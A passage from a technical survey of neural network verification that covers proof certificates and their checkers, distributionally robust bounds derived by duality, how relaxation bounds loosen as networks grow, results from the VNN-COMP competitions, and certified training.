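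Smaller proofs also let the verifier finish more problems. With 16 gigabytes available, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems and produced 82 proofs. Deleting unused lemmas during the search, without the second step, eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of proofs to 107, although 29 problems then reached the five-hour time limit. These reductions don't remove leaves, because the proof must refute every case, so the exponential growth remains.

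### Learning from proofs

A Farkas vector can also help the search skip cases. Suppose a verifier refutes the case with neuron A on, B off and C on, but the contradiction uses only the limits that come from A and C. Then no counterexample can have both A and C on, whether B is on or off. The verifier can record this as a learned clause, "A is off or C is off", and skip every later case that violates it.

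Isac, Refaeli and colleagues built a verifier around this idea in *PICID* (2026). It combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver that handles the splits and clauses. Minimising a proof also shortens the clause learned from it, and a shorter clause excludes more cases. Clause learning would not shorten the proof for the n copies of the running example, because every contradiction there needs all n splits, so each clause would exclude only one leaf.

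PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logical solvers, and Carcara, an independent checker, verifies them with exact arithmetic. If PICID finds that one of its Farkas vectors is wrong, it writes a "hole", which marks a step that lacks proof. When the specification held, PICID solved the problems in its four benchmarks 2.3 to 5 times as fast, on average, as a version of Marabou that writes Alethe proofs. The largest networks in these benchmarks had 1,024 neurons.

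More than 99% of the proofs were valid. Most of the exceptions came from CERSYVE, where rounding errors caused trouble. Carcara rejected two proofs outright. In another problem, PICID reported that the specification held although Marabou had found a counterexample. Someone who read only the verdict would have accepted a false guarantee, but PICID's proof contained holes that marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

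### Checking the checker

A C++ checker may itself contain bugs and rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a version of Marabou's checker rewritten in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra does exact arithmetic on numbers of any length, and its prover can verify that the checker is correct. The full correctness proof was still unfinished, but some of the linear algebra it needs had been proved. The Imandra checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ version on ACAS Xu proofs, but it finished every example in under 40 minutes.

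In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) used the classical Farkas lemma to verify the core of the Imandra checker, and left the soundness of the whole program to later work. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues write that they know of no other formally verified checker for such proofs. They add that the Imandra checker is restricted to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations that verifiers use. Carcara has no formal correctness proof, but it is mature and has far less code than PICID.

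### Certificates from tools that use graphics processors

The fastest verifiers compute their bounds with backward passes on graphics processors rather than by solving linear programs. One of them, NeuralSAT, exports proofs using the method of Duong and colleagues. Isac and colleagues describe these proofs as more compact and less detailed than PICID's. NeuralSAT's checker must repeatedly call an optimisation solver to fill in the steps the proofs omit. That solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can introduce the same rounding errors as the verifier.

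On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT's extra speed came with fewer checked proofs. NeuralSAT proved 135 specifications, and PICID proved 110 using 16 processor cores, but 98 of PICID's proofs passed their check, against 58 of NeuralSAT's. Of NeuralSAT's other results, 55 came without a proof and 22 had proofs whose checks ran out of time or memory. Technical problems with the proof export kept NeuralSAT's proofs for the other benchmarks out of the comparison, so these counts may understate what the method can do.

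In the description of its 2026 competition entry that Ladner and colleagues reprint, the α,β-CROWN team mentions no exported certificate. The competition's rules don't require one. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that the organisers can run, but a tool that reports "holds" gets full points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

Such a tool already computes the multipliers needed for a certificate. For each leaf, it could save the slopes α, the split multipliers β and the multipliers on any cuts. A checker could then repeat the backward pass in exact arithmetic, though it would also need the slopes used to compute every neuron's limits and a proof of each cut. Isac and colleagues regard these bounding methods as intrinsically complex to prove, and list support for them in PICID as future work.

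## Guarantees for every distribution in a class

In the running example on the unit square, suppose any output y ≥ 0.8 is unacceptable. The input (1, 1) produces such an output, so no certificate can rule out unacceptable outputs. But if engineers know that each input coordinate averages at most 0.1 over the population, a dual certificate can give an upper bound on the probability of an unacceptable output under every distribution with such averages.

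### A function that bounds a probability

The certificate is a function q of the inputs that is at least 1 wherever the output is unacceptable and at least 0 everywhere else. Its average is therefore at least the probability of an unacceptable output. If q is simple enough that the definition of the class puts an upper bound on its average, the same bound applies to that probability for every distribution in the class.

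In the example, q = (x1 + x2)/0.8 works because x1 + x2 is never negative and is at least 0.8 whenever the output y, which is the larger input, is at least 0.8. The average of q is at most (0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25, so the chance that y ≥ 0.8 is at most 25% under every distribution in the class. One distribution attains this limit. It assigns probability 1/8 to each of (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) and 3/4 to (0, 0), so both means are 0.1.

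This calculation is Markov's inequality applied to x1 + x2. According to *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2013), Chebyshev solved the underlying problem and his student Markov gave the proof in his thesis.

The general version covers all distributions on the input set for which chosen functions f₁, …, fₘ have averages u₁, …, uₘ. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the output for x is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The multipliers λ₀, …, λₘ must satisfy

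λ₀ + λ₁f₁(x) + … + λₘfₘ(x) ≥ ℓ(x) for every x in the input set.

Averaging both sides shows that the chance is at most λ₀ + λ₁u₁ + … + λₘuₘ. If the engineers know only upper limits on the averages, λ₁ to λₘ must also be non-negative. The same argument works for other losses ℓ, such as the output itself, but bounds an average instead of a chance. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the best multipliers give the exact worst case under mild conditions. The main condition is that at least one permitted combination of averages lies strictly inside the range that distributions on the input set can produce.

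The certificate also defines a separating hyperplane in the space of distributions. Mixing two distributions mixes their averages of q in the same proportion, so the distributions for which q averages exactly 0.25 form a hyperplane. The average is at most 0.25 for every distribution in the class and greater than 0.25 for every distribution with a failure chance above 25%.

In the earlier picture of dots and a ruler, each dot is now a distribution whose horizontal position is the average of x1 + x2 and whose height is the chance of an unacceptable output. A ruler through (0, 0) and (0.8, 1) lies on or above every dot and has a height of 0.25 at the permitted average of 0.2. Any mixture of two distributions is also a distribution, so the cloud of dots contains the straight line between any two of them. This means the cloud has no dent, so moving from inputs to distributions creates no relaxation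 gap of its own.

### Checking the function on the network

A gap can still arise in proving that q ≥ 1 wherever y ≥ 0.8. This claim covers every input, so proving it is a network verification problem. The triangle relaxation gives y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, so y ≥ 0.8 implies only that x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6. This proves the claim for q = (x1 + x2)/0.6, which raises the bound to 0.2/0.6, or 1/3.

No other choice of q can bound the failure probability below 1/3 with this relaxation. The relaxed network can output 0.8 at (0.6, 0) and at (0, 0.6), where the real network outputs 0.6. A distribution that picks each of these points with probability 1/6, and (0, 0) otherwise, belongs to the class and makes the relaxed network fail with probability 1/3.

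Two of the tighter methods described earlier each restore the bound of 25%. One splits on the sign of x1 − x2. The other adds the inequality v ≤ x1 for the ReLU's output v, which gives y = x2 + v ≤ x1 + x2.

Larger networks make this step harder. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) notes that the best bound from means and covariances can be computed efficiently if the bad event is a union of finitely many suitable convex sets. The unacceptable inputs of a ReLU network form such a union, but the union may contain as many sets as the network has linear regions.

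### Adding moments

A moment is the average of a power of a quantity. Knowing more moments narrows the class and allows q to be a polynomial of higher degree. For example, suppose a score X has mean 0 and variance 1, and the bad event is X ≥ 2. The function (2X + 1)²/25 is at least 1 when X ≥ 2, and its average is (4 + 1)/25, so the probability of the bad event is at most 1/5.

If the average of X⁴ is also at most 3, its value for a bell curve, the function (3X² − 1)²/121 lowers the bound on the probability to 2/11. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact worst case for every threshold and every limit on the fourth moment. A limit of 3 does not lower the worst case for thresholds between about 0.52 and 1.93 standard deviations. Further out, it does, and the threshold that keeps the worst-case probability at 1% falls from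 9.95 standard deviations to 3.88. A separate program rechecks the polynomial certificates in exact arithmetic.

Li and colleagues suggest applying their result to a classifier's margin, the amount by which the right label's score exceeds the others. The moments then describe the network's output, so using the result requires justifying the moments but not analysing the network.

Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs instead. The method bounds the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss over the worst share ε of cases, such as the worst 20%. For a quadratic loss L, the worst value over the class is the smallest possible value of

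β + (average of q)/ε,

where β is any number and q is any quadratic function that is at least 0 and at least L − β everywhere. The mean and covariance fix the average of q, and a semidefinite program finds the best q and β. Quadratic conditions on the ReLUs, each with its own multiplier, connect this calculation to the network.

Kishida tested the method only on very small networks, a controller with three hidden neurons and a digit classifier with 32. The digit test is weak evidence that the method works. It used samples from several distributions that were intended to share the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The network misclassified 5.7% of the samples from the heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution, and its average margin over the worst 20% of them was −0.092. This negative average contradicts any guarantee that the average is positive for the whole class, unless sampling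 error explains it.

Some recent certificates treat the AI system as a black box and use only measured frequencies. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) bounds the chance that all parts of an AI agent work when nobody knows how their failures are related. Suppose each of ten parts works 95% of the time. Let hᵢ be 1 if part i works and 0 if it fails. The function h₁ + … + h₁₀ − 9 equals 1 if every part works and is at most 0 otherwise, so its average, 0.5, is a lower bound on the chance that all ten work. Assuming independence would give 60%, but the true figure is 50% if no two parts ever fail together. The paper's linear program, which has 2^m variables for m parts, finds the best such bound when frequencies for some combinations of parts are also available.

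*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses quadratic functions to bound the accuracy of a majority vote over repeated calls to a language model. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies between questions. Three independent calls produce a correct majority with probability 3p² − 2p³. Suppose single calls are right 70% of the time on average, and two calls are both right 55% of the time, so p averages 0.7 and p² averages 0.55. The function 2.5p − p² − 0.5 is never above 3p² − 2p³ for p between 0 and 1, because the difference is 2(1 − p)(p − 0.5)². Its average is 0.70, so the vote is right at least 70% of the time. This bound doesn't show that voting improves on a single call, and voting gives no improvement if p is 0.5 on 60% of the questions and 1 on the rest.

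These guarantees all cover a whole class of distributions, whereas *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds a network's failure probability for one known Gaussian distribution of inputs. Its bounds may not hold if the inputs follow another distribution.

### Distributions near a reference

Very different distributions can share the same moments. Engineers who have sample data can instead consider every distribution close to a reference distribution, such as the sample itself. A function c(x, x₀) sets the penalty for moving one unit of probability from x₀ to x. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other, and the class contains every distribution within distance ρ of the reference.

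Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use the dual for this class. Its multiplier is a price γ ≥ 0 per unit of cost. For each reference input x₀, let

φ(x₀) = the maximum over x of ℓ(x) − γc(x, x₀).

This is the largest loss that an opponent can cause by moving x₀, after paying for the move. By definition, ℓ(x) ≤ φ(x₀) + γc(x, x₀) for every pair of inputs. Averaging this inequality over the cheapest way to move the probability gives

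average loss under the new distribution ≤ average of φ under the reference + γρ.

Every nonnegative dual multiplier therefore gives a valid bound. Sinha and colleagues state that, for continuous losses and transport costs, the smallest of these bounds equals the exact worst case.

In the running example, let the reference put all its probability at (0.2, 0.2). Let the cost be the larger of the changes in the two coordinates, and let ρ be 0.06. The nearest input with y ≥ 0.8 is at distance 0.6, for example (0.8, 0.2). Moving there causes a loss of 1 and costs 0.6γ, while staying put causes no loss. The bound is therefore

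max(0, 1 − 0.6γ) + 0.06γ.

A price of 1 gives 0.46. The best price, 1/0.6, gives 0.1, and moving a tenth of the probability to (0.8, 0.2) attains it.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) draws the same bound as a curve. For each distance t, the growth function gives the largest increase in loss from moving a reference input by at most t. In the example, it is 0 below a distance of 0.6 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve above it rises in a straight line from 0 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 0.6, so its height at the budget of 0.06 is 0.1. With several reference inputs, Chu uses the largest growth among them, which can make the bound looser than the exact worst case.

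In a stricter class, no input may move further than a distance ε. The worst average loss is then essentially the average, over the reference inputs, of the worst loss within ε of each. The certified error rates reported earlier for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are therefore guarantees for this class, centred on the test images. In the running example, no input within 0.06 of (0.2, 0.2) is bad, so the chance of a bad input is zero. The Wasserstein class with a budget of 0.06 gives 10% because it allows rare, large moves.

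### Bounding the inner maximum

Computing φ(x₀) requires maximising over all inputs to the network. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on that maximum, which an attack cannot provide. In the running example with a dual multiplier of 1, the true value of φ is 0.4. A search that missed every bad input would give φ = 0 and a bound of 0.06 on the chance of a bad input, which is below the true worst case of 0.1.

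Convex relaxations provide valid bounds. With limits computed over the whole unit square, the triangle relaxation shows only that bad inputs satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6. The nearest point to (0.2, 0.2) that satisfies this inequality is (0.3, 0.3), at distance 0.1, so a multiplier of 10 makes φ zero and gives a bound of 0.6. If the verifier recomputes the limits on a smaller box around (0.2, 0.2), the same relaxation proves that no bad input is closer than 1/3. A multiplier of 3 is then enough to make φ zero, which lowers the bound to 0.18.

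This calculation turns ordinary robustness certificates into distributional ones. If the certificates show that no input within distance r of any reference input produces an unacceptable output, the chance of such an output is at most ρ/r. The guarantee in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) has a similar term, which depends on the ratio between the Wasserstein radius and the radius for single inputs.

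Sinha and colleagues avoid relaxations by using a smooth loss and a large penalty on distribution shift. If the loss curves upwards less sharply than the penalty, the loss minus the penalty is concave, so gradient ascent can find its single peak. This requires smooth activation functions, because the maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The method also covers only small or moderate shifts, because a large penalty corresponds to a small allowed shift.

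Even with smooth activations, the difference was concave at the chosen penalty weight for only 98% of the training images in the main experiment, which used an MNIST network. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have stopped below the true maximum, so the computed figure is not a complete proof for that network.

Another shortcut is to estimate the worst case from the slope of the loss at the reference inputs. Chu points out that this estimate becomes accurate only as the budget approaches zero, and that it isn't an upper bound. In the running example, the loss is flat around (0.2, 0.2), so anyone using its slope would predict no failures. Chu instead bounds the growth of each layer over all inputs and combines these bounds through the network. The method covers smooth activations, attention layers and normalisation layers.

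### What depends on the sample

The duality argument holds for any reference distribution. If the reference is a set of test images, the result is a mathematical fact about distributions near those images. A statistical argument is needed only to extend the result to distributions near the population the images came from.

Sinha and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every network of a given design at once, so it also covers a network trained on the same sample. With high probability over the draw of n examples, the worst-case loss over distributions near the true population is at most the computed bound plus an error term. For a design with d adjustable parameters, this term scales roughly as √(d/n). They concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plotted certificates.

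The argument is simpler if the engineers fix the network and the dual variable before they draw the test data. When ℓ is 0 or 1, φ lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With 10,000 independent test inputs, the true average of φ exceeds the test average by more than 0.0152 with probability at most 1%. Adding 0.0152 to the bound therefore gives a guarantee about the population with 99% confidence.

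The budget can also be set large enough to account for sampling error. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius so that the class contains the true distribution with a stated probability. In high dimensions, this can require a very large radius. Chu notes that with N samples and n input dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks only as N^(−1/n). Halving it takes 2^n times as many samples, or about 1,000 times as many for ten inputs and 10^236 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

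### Changing the probabilities of known inputs

A divergence class limits how far a distribution can change the probabilities that the reference assigns. The best-known example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For a budget r, the dual that Kuhn and colleagues derive simplifies to the bound

λr + λ ln(average of e^(ℓ/λ) under the reference),

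which is valid for every λ > 0. Suppose the network fails on 1% of inputs under the reference, and r is 0.1. At λ = 0.46, the bound on the failure rate is about 8.1%, which is close to the exact worst case.

This calculation needs only the failure rate under the reference, so nobody has to search for bad inputs. But every distribution in the class gives zero probability to any input that has zero probability under the reference. If the reference puts all its probability at (0.2, 0.2), the class contains only the reference, and the certified chance of failure is zero for any budget. Sinha and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance partly because it allows for inputs that the sample doesn't contain.

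Other divergences allow new inputs. Total variation, for example, allows a fraction r of the probability to move anywhere in the input set. Its dual has an extra condition involving the largest loss over the whole set, so it requires network verification again.

### A function at every layer

A single function of the inputs may be hard to check against a deep network, so *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) uses a function at every layer. This method, called the functional Lagrangian, also handles networks that are themselves random, such as those that switch off neurons at random when they make a prediction.

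Let xₖ be the activations after layer k, and let c(x_K) be the quantity whose average the specification limits. For any functions λ₁, …, λ_K, every run of the network satisfies

c(x_K) = [c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)] + Σ [λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(xₖ)] + λ₁(x₁),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1, because the added terms cancel. The next step is to average both sides over the inputs and any randomness in the network. The average of each bracket is at most its maximum over all activations within that layer's limits. (If the layer is random, the bracket first averages λₖ₊₁ over that randomness.) Only the last term still depends on the class, and it is at most the largest average of λ₁ that any distribution in the class produces.

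The sum of these maxima is an upper bound for every choice of functions, which is the soundness part of the paper's theorem. The theorem also shows that some choice gives the exact worst case. That choice sets λ_K = c and lets each earlier λₖ(x) be the average result of running the rest of the network from x. All the brackets are then zero, but the last term is the original problem, so it is just as hard to evaluate. Practical methods use simpler functions. Linear functions give the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, and quadratic functions, with a suitable grouping of layers, give a semidefinite dual.

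The search for good functions may use approximate maxima, but the final evaluation must use exact maxima or upper bounds on them, for the same reason as with φ.

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on a detector of unfamiliar images, which flags an image if the classifier isn't confident in any label. They measured the detector's quality by its AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one. The unfamiliar images carried noise of at most 0.04 per pixel, drawn from any distribution in a class. For every distribution in the class, the noise in different pixels is independent, and the average of e^(tω) is at most e^(σ²t²/2) for every t, where ω is the noise in one pixel and σ is 0.1.

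This condition suggests using an exponential function for the first layer. If w is the noise vector and g is any vector of weights, independence implies that the average of e^(g·w) is at most e^(σ²|g|²/2), where |g| is the Euclidean length of g. The class therefore limits the average of the exponential, as it limited the average of x1 + x2 in the running example.

Bound propagation, which uses only the noise limits, gave a certified AUC of 5.4% for a convolutional network with 9,972 neurons. Linear functions, which also use the mean, gave 5.6%, and adding the exponential raised this to 23.2%. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, so even the highest of these certified values doesn't prove that the detector is better than guessing.

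Judging from the stated numbers, the improvement over linear functions came from assuming that the noise is independent between pixels. By Hoeffding's lemma, any noise with mean zero and magnitude at most 0.04 satisfies the exponential condition with σ = 0.04, so setting σ to 0.1 requires nothing beyond a mean of zero. The guarantee doesn't cover blur or changes in lighting, because they affect neighbouring pixels together.

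The method also improved guarantees for random networks, using only linear functions. One such network has 11.8 million neurons and switches some off at random. For colour photographs with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel, bound propagation certified an AUC of 0% on this network, while the functional Lagrangian certified 29.5%. An attack showed that the true AUC was at most 67.4%.

Such functions can also depend on time. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) searches for a function of a system's state and time that is at least 1 on all unsafe states, and uses it to bound the chance that the system becomes unsafe.

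## How the bounds loosen as networks grow

Certificates for single inputs and for classes of distributions both depend on bounds for a network's inner layers, and these bounds usually loosen as the network grows. Greater depth and width loosen them, as do a larger input set and training that ignores certification. Because these causes work differently, one network can be much harder to certify than another with the same number of parameters.

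### Depth

The running example extends to a knockout tournament. A network can find the largest of four numbers by taking the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two winners, and k rounds handle 2^k numbers. If every input lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible output is 1, however many rounds there are. The upper bounds are much higher:

| Rounds | Inputs | Interval arithmetic | Triangle, limits from the same relaxation | Triangle, exact limits |
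|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 57.7 | 6 |

Suppose the triangle relaxation lets the winners of one round reach B. The next neuron receives the difference between two winners, which can then lie between −B and B. When the winners are equal, this neuron's triangle adds B/2 to the bound, so each round multiplies the bound by 1.5. With the exact limits, −1 and 1, each round would add only 0.5. Most of the growth therefore comes from loose limits on the inner neurons.

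In interval arithmetic, the width of a neuron's pre-activation range is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU never widens a range, but it doesn't undo the overestimate. Each layer multiplies the widths by its matrix of absolute weights, |W|. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, the widths grow like ρ^k over k layers, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of |W|.

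That paper spreads verification over two graphics processors. To reduce communication between them, one of its methods keeps CROWN's backward pass for the output but uses intervals to bound some inner neurons. The researchers compared its output bounds with those from using CROWN throughout, on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer and pixel changes of up to 0.02. The two sets of bounds agreed to seven decimal places for the two-layer network, but differed by up to 5.6 for the four-layer network and up to 792 for the six-layer one. Both sets are valid, so the 792 is how much looser the method's bounds were than CROWN's. The distance to the true worst case is unknown.

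### Width

The same paper gives a small example of how interval arithmetic fails to account for cancellation. Two neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the next layer adds them to get 2x1. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true range is −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it lets x2 be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second.

This error grows as layers get wider. If n is a power of two, there is an n-by-n matrix of +1s and −1s that, applied twice, multiplies any input by n. Interval arithmetic multiplies the width of the intervals by n at each layer, or n² over two layers, so it overestimates the range by a factor of n. This factor compounds with each further pair of layers. For layers of 64 neurons, it is 64 after two layers and about a billion after ten, provided that every ReLU stays on.

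CROWN would make no error on this network, because it tracks cancellation exactly through stable neurons. Its errors come from unstable neurons, and a wider layer usually has more of them. For the sum of n separate copies of the running example, the gap is 0.5n, so it grows in proportion to the width. If the next layer averages the copies instead of adding them, the gap stays at 0.5. So the effect of width on linear bounds depends on how later weights combine the errors.

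Ladner and colleagues report CIFAR-10 results for two versions of a seven-layer convolutional network trained to be certifiable. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images for the standard version and 14.3% for a wider one. These timeouts measure the looseness of the bounds only indirectly, because they count images still undecided after up to 1,000 seconds of branch and bound. Widening made almost no difference at 8/255, where the networks had learned different weights.

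In *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compared deeper networks with wider ones that had roughly the same number of parameters. They trained the networks to imitate a hilly function of two inputs, each between −3 and 3, and used the solver Gurobi to find each network's minimum. The function's own minimum is about −6.55.

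In a network with about 200,000 parameters, arranged in 20 layers of 102 neurons, the lower and upper interval limits on a neuron were about 10^10 apart on average. Gurobi's first linear program, which relaxes each ReLU between its limits, gave a bound about 10^13 away from the best output found. Networks of the same size with two layers of 455 neurons had narrower limits and a smaller gap. These figures come from a linear program that starts from interval limits and covers the whole input domain. They would probably be far smaller with CROWN's limits or with a small region around one input.

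### The size of the input set

A larger input set loosens linear bounds in two ways. More neurons become unstable, because their ranges now cross zero, and the triangles of neurons that were already unstable get taller. For a neuron whose range has centre c and half-width r, with r greater than |c|, the triangle height given earlier, −lu/(u − l), becomes

(r² − c²)/(2r).

For c = 0.1, the neuron is stable until the half-width r exceeds 0.1. The height is 0.075 at r = 0.2 and about 0.19 at r = 0.4, so doubling r multiplies the error by 2.5. In the first layer, r is proportional to the allowed change in the inputs. In later layers it can grow faster, because it also includes the errors of earlier layers.

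Every neuron in the tournament network has a range centred on zero, so shrinking the input box reduces the height of each neuron's triangle but leaves every neuron unstable. If every input lies between 1 − h and 1, the triangle bound after k rounds exceeds the true maximum by (1.5^k − 1)h.

The adversarially trained networks of Salman and colleagues fit this pattern: the bounds overstate the robust error much more at ε = 0.1 than at 0.03. However, each ε had its own network, so the size of the input set may not explain the whole increase.

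### Weights that nobody trained for certification

Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and takes no account of how tight the bounds are. One of the problem sets that Ladner and colleagues describe, ReluSplitter, exploits this. Its designers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, a neuron that is always on outputs z, and for any number t,

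z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z).

If t lies inside the range of z, this replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones. The network's behaviour is unchanged, but a verifier has more neurons to relax or split.

Pruning shrinks a network by setting some weights to zero or deleting whole neurons. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that setting a weight to zero never widens any neuron's interval limits. Retraining afterwards could widen them again, but the limits still narrowed in their experiments. Pruning had the strongest effect when training included a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. Deleting 60% of the neurons after such training narrowed the limits by up to ten orders of magnitude. Pruning also shrank the gap in Gurobi's first linear program by up to twelve orders of magnitude.

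Gurobi could then find the exact minimum of the largest networks within its two-hour limit. Without the special penalty, the researchers had to delete 80% of the neurons to achieve this. Pruning made the deep, narrow networks less accurate than the others, especially the small ones. Pruning also produces a different network, so the resulting certificate does not cover the original.

### Memory, time and looseness

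A verifier can fail to reach an answer because its bounds are too loose, or because it runs out of memory or time. Even a single CROWN pass can run out of memory if the network is very wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* tested a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. That layer's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, and bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs took 26.8 gigabytes on one processor. Splitting the matrices between two processors reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes on each.

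During branch and bound, the weights take up little of the memory. The six-layer MNIST network has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but the same paper reports that the slopes α took about 1.5 gigabytes when the verifier handled 4,096 cases at once. Each case needs its own slope for every unstable neuron and every output requirement. With 512 cases at a time, peak memory was about 0.2 gigabytes. A verifier can therefore save memory by processing fewer cases together, but the run takes longer.

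Loose bounds also slow verification, because they force more splits. Results from VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, don't show which limit stops current tools most often, since the scoring treats a timeout, a crash and an answer of "unknown" alike. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* names GPU memory as the practical limit. But Ladner and colleagues report that, on six networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem.

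### Results from the verification competition

Competition organisers run every tool on the same problems, on cloud computers of equal cost. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular problem sets, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in 24 regular sets. The problems covered image classification, aircraft collision warnings, the stability of a drone controller and limits on a power grid, among other uses.

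α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 and solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved that 1,982 specifications held and found counterexamples to 1,182. Second place went to vibecheck, with 3,108 problems solved. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets. The last column includes the problems on which it reached no answer.

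| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| SafeNLP, short texts | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
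| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on the largest network, VGG16, using a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. It failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers, although VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The sets are not directly comparable, because some VGG16 problems change only a single pixel, while the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets exclude images that a simple CROWN pass could certify. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign specifications.

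One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, without branching. It proved 120 of the 121 true specifications for malware detection, but only 161 of 418 for short texts and 54 of 139 for ACAS Xu. Without branching, the bounds can be too loose to settle a problem even on networks as small as those of ACAS Xu.

### Wrong answers in the competition

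Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, two for SobolBox, and one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA. These counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so not every incorrect result is a false guarantee. Agate's developer attributes part of the tool's poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

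A low penalty count is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because a tool that guesses well can receive almost as few penalties as one that proves its answers. SobolBox reports that a specification holds when sampling and local searches find no violation, a method that is unsound according to its own description. This answer was correct, as far as anyone could tell, on 204 problems, and SobolBox received only two penalties on the whole regular track.

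The vision transformer problems show the same weakness. ACT reported that all 200 specifications held, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove, and no tool produced a counterexample. ACT may be right, but the designers had already removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound tools.

Two other sets test soundness more directly. The SAT ReLU networks encode logical formulas whose answers the designers know in advance, and SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN's single incorrect result came from SoundnessBench. The organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a specification holds.

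### Certified training

If the weights can still be changed, training against a bound may avoid much of the looseness. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, as Wong and Kolter did with their dual network, whereas adversarial training reduces only the lower bound that an attack finds. Once the upper bound for an example is low enough, the network is provably correct on every permitted change to that example.

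Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the main methods. The oldest of them, interval bound propagation (IBP), minimises

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (interval bound on the worst loss).

Training starts with κ = 1 and a small input set. The set then grows to its full size while κ falls, because starting with the full bound makes training unstable.

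Newer methods mix in adversarial training. MTL-IBP replaces the ordinary loss with the loss that an attack achieves, and combines it with the IBP loss in a fixed mixture. SABR passes through the network only a smaller box around a high-loss input that an attack has found. It doesn't cover the whole input set, so SABR's training loss is not a valid bound. Any final guarantee is still sound, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

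Surprisingly, intervals give the best results in training, although they are the loosest of the common relaxations. This may be because interval widths depend directly on the absolute values of the weights, which gives training a simple way to reduce the widths. Tighter relaxations can be harder to optimise.

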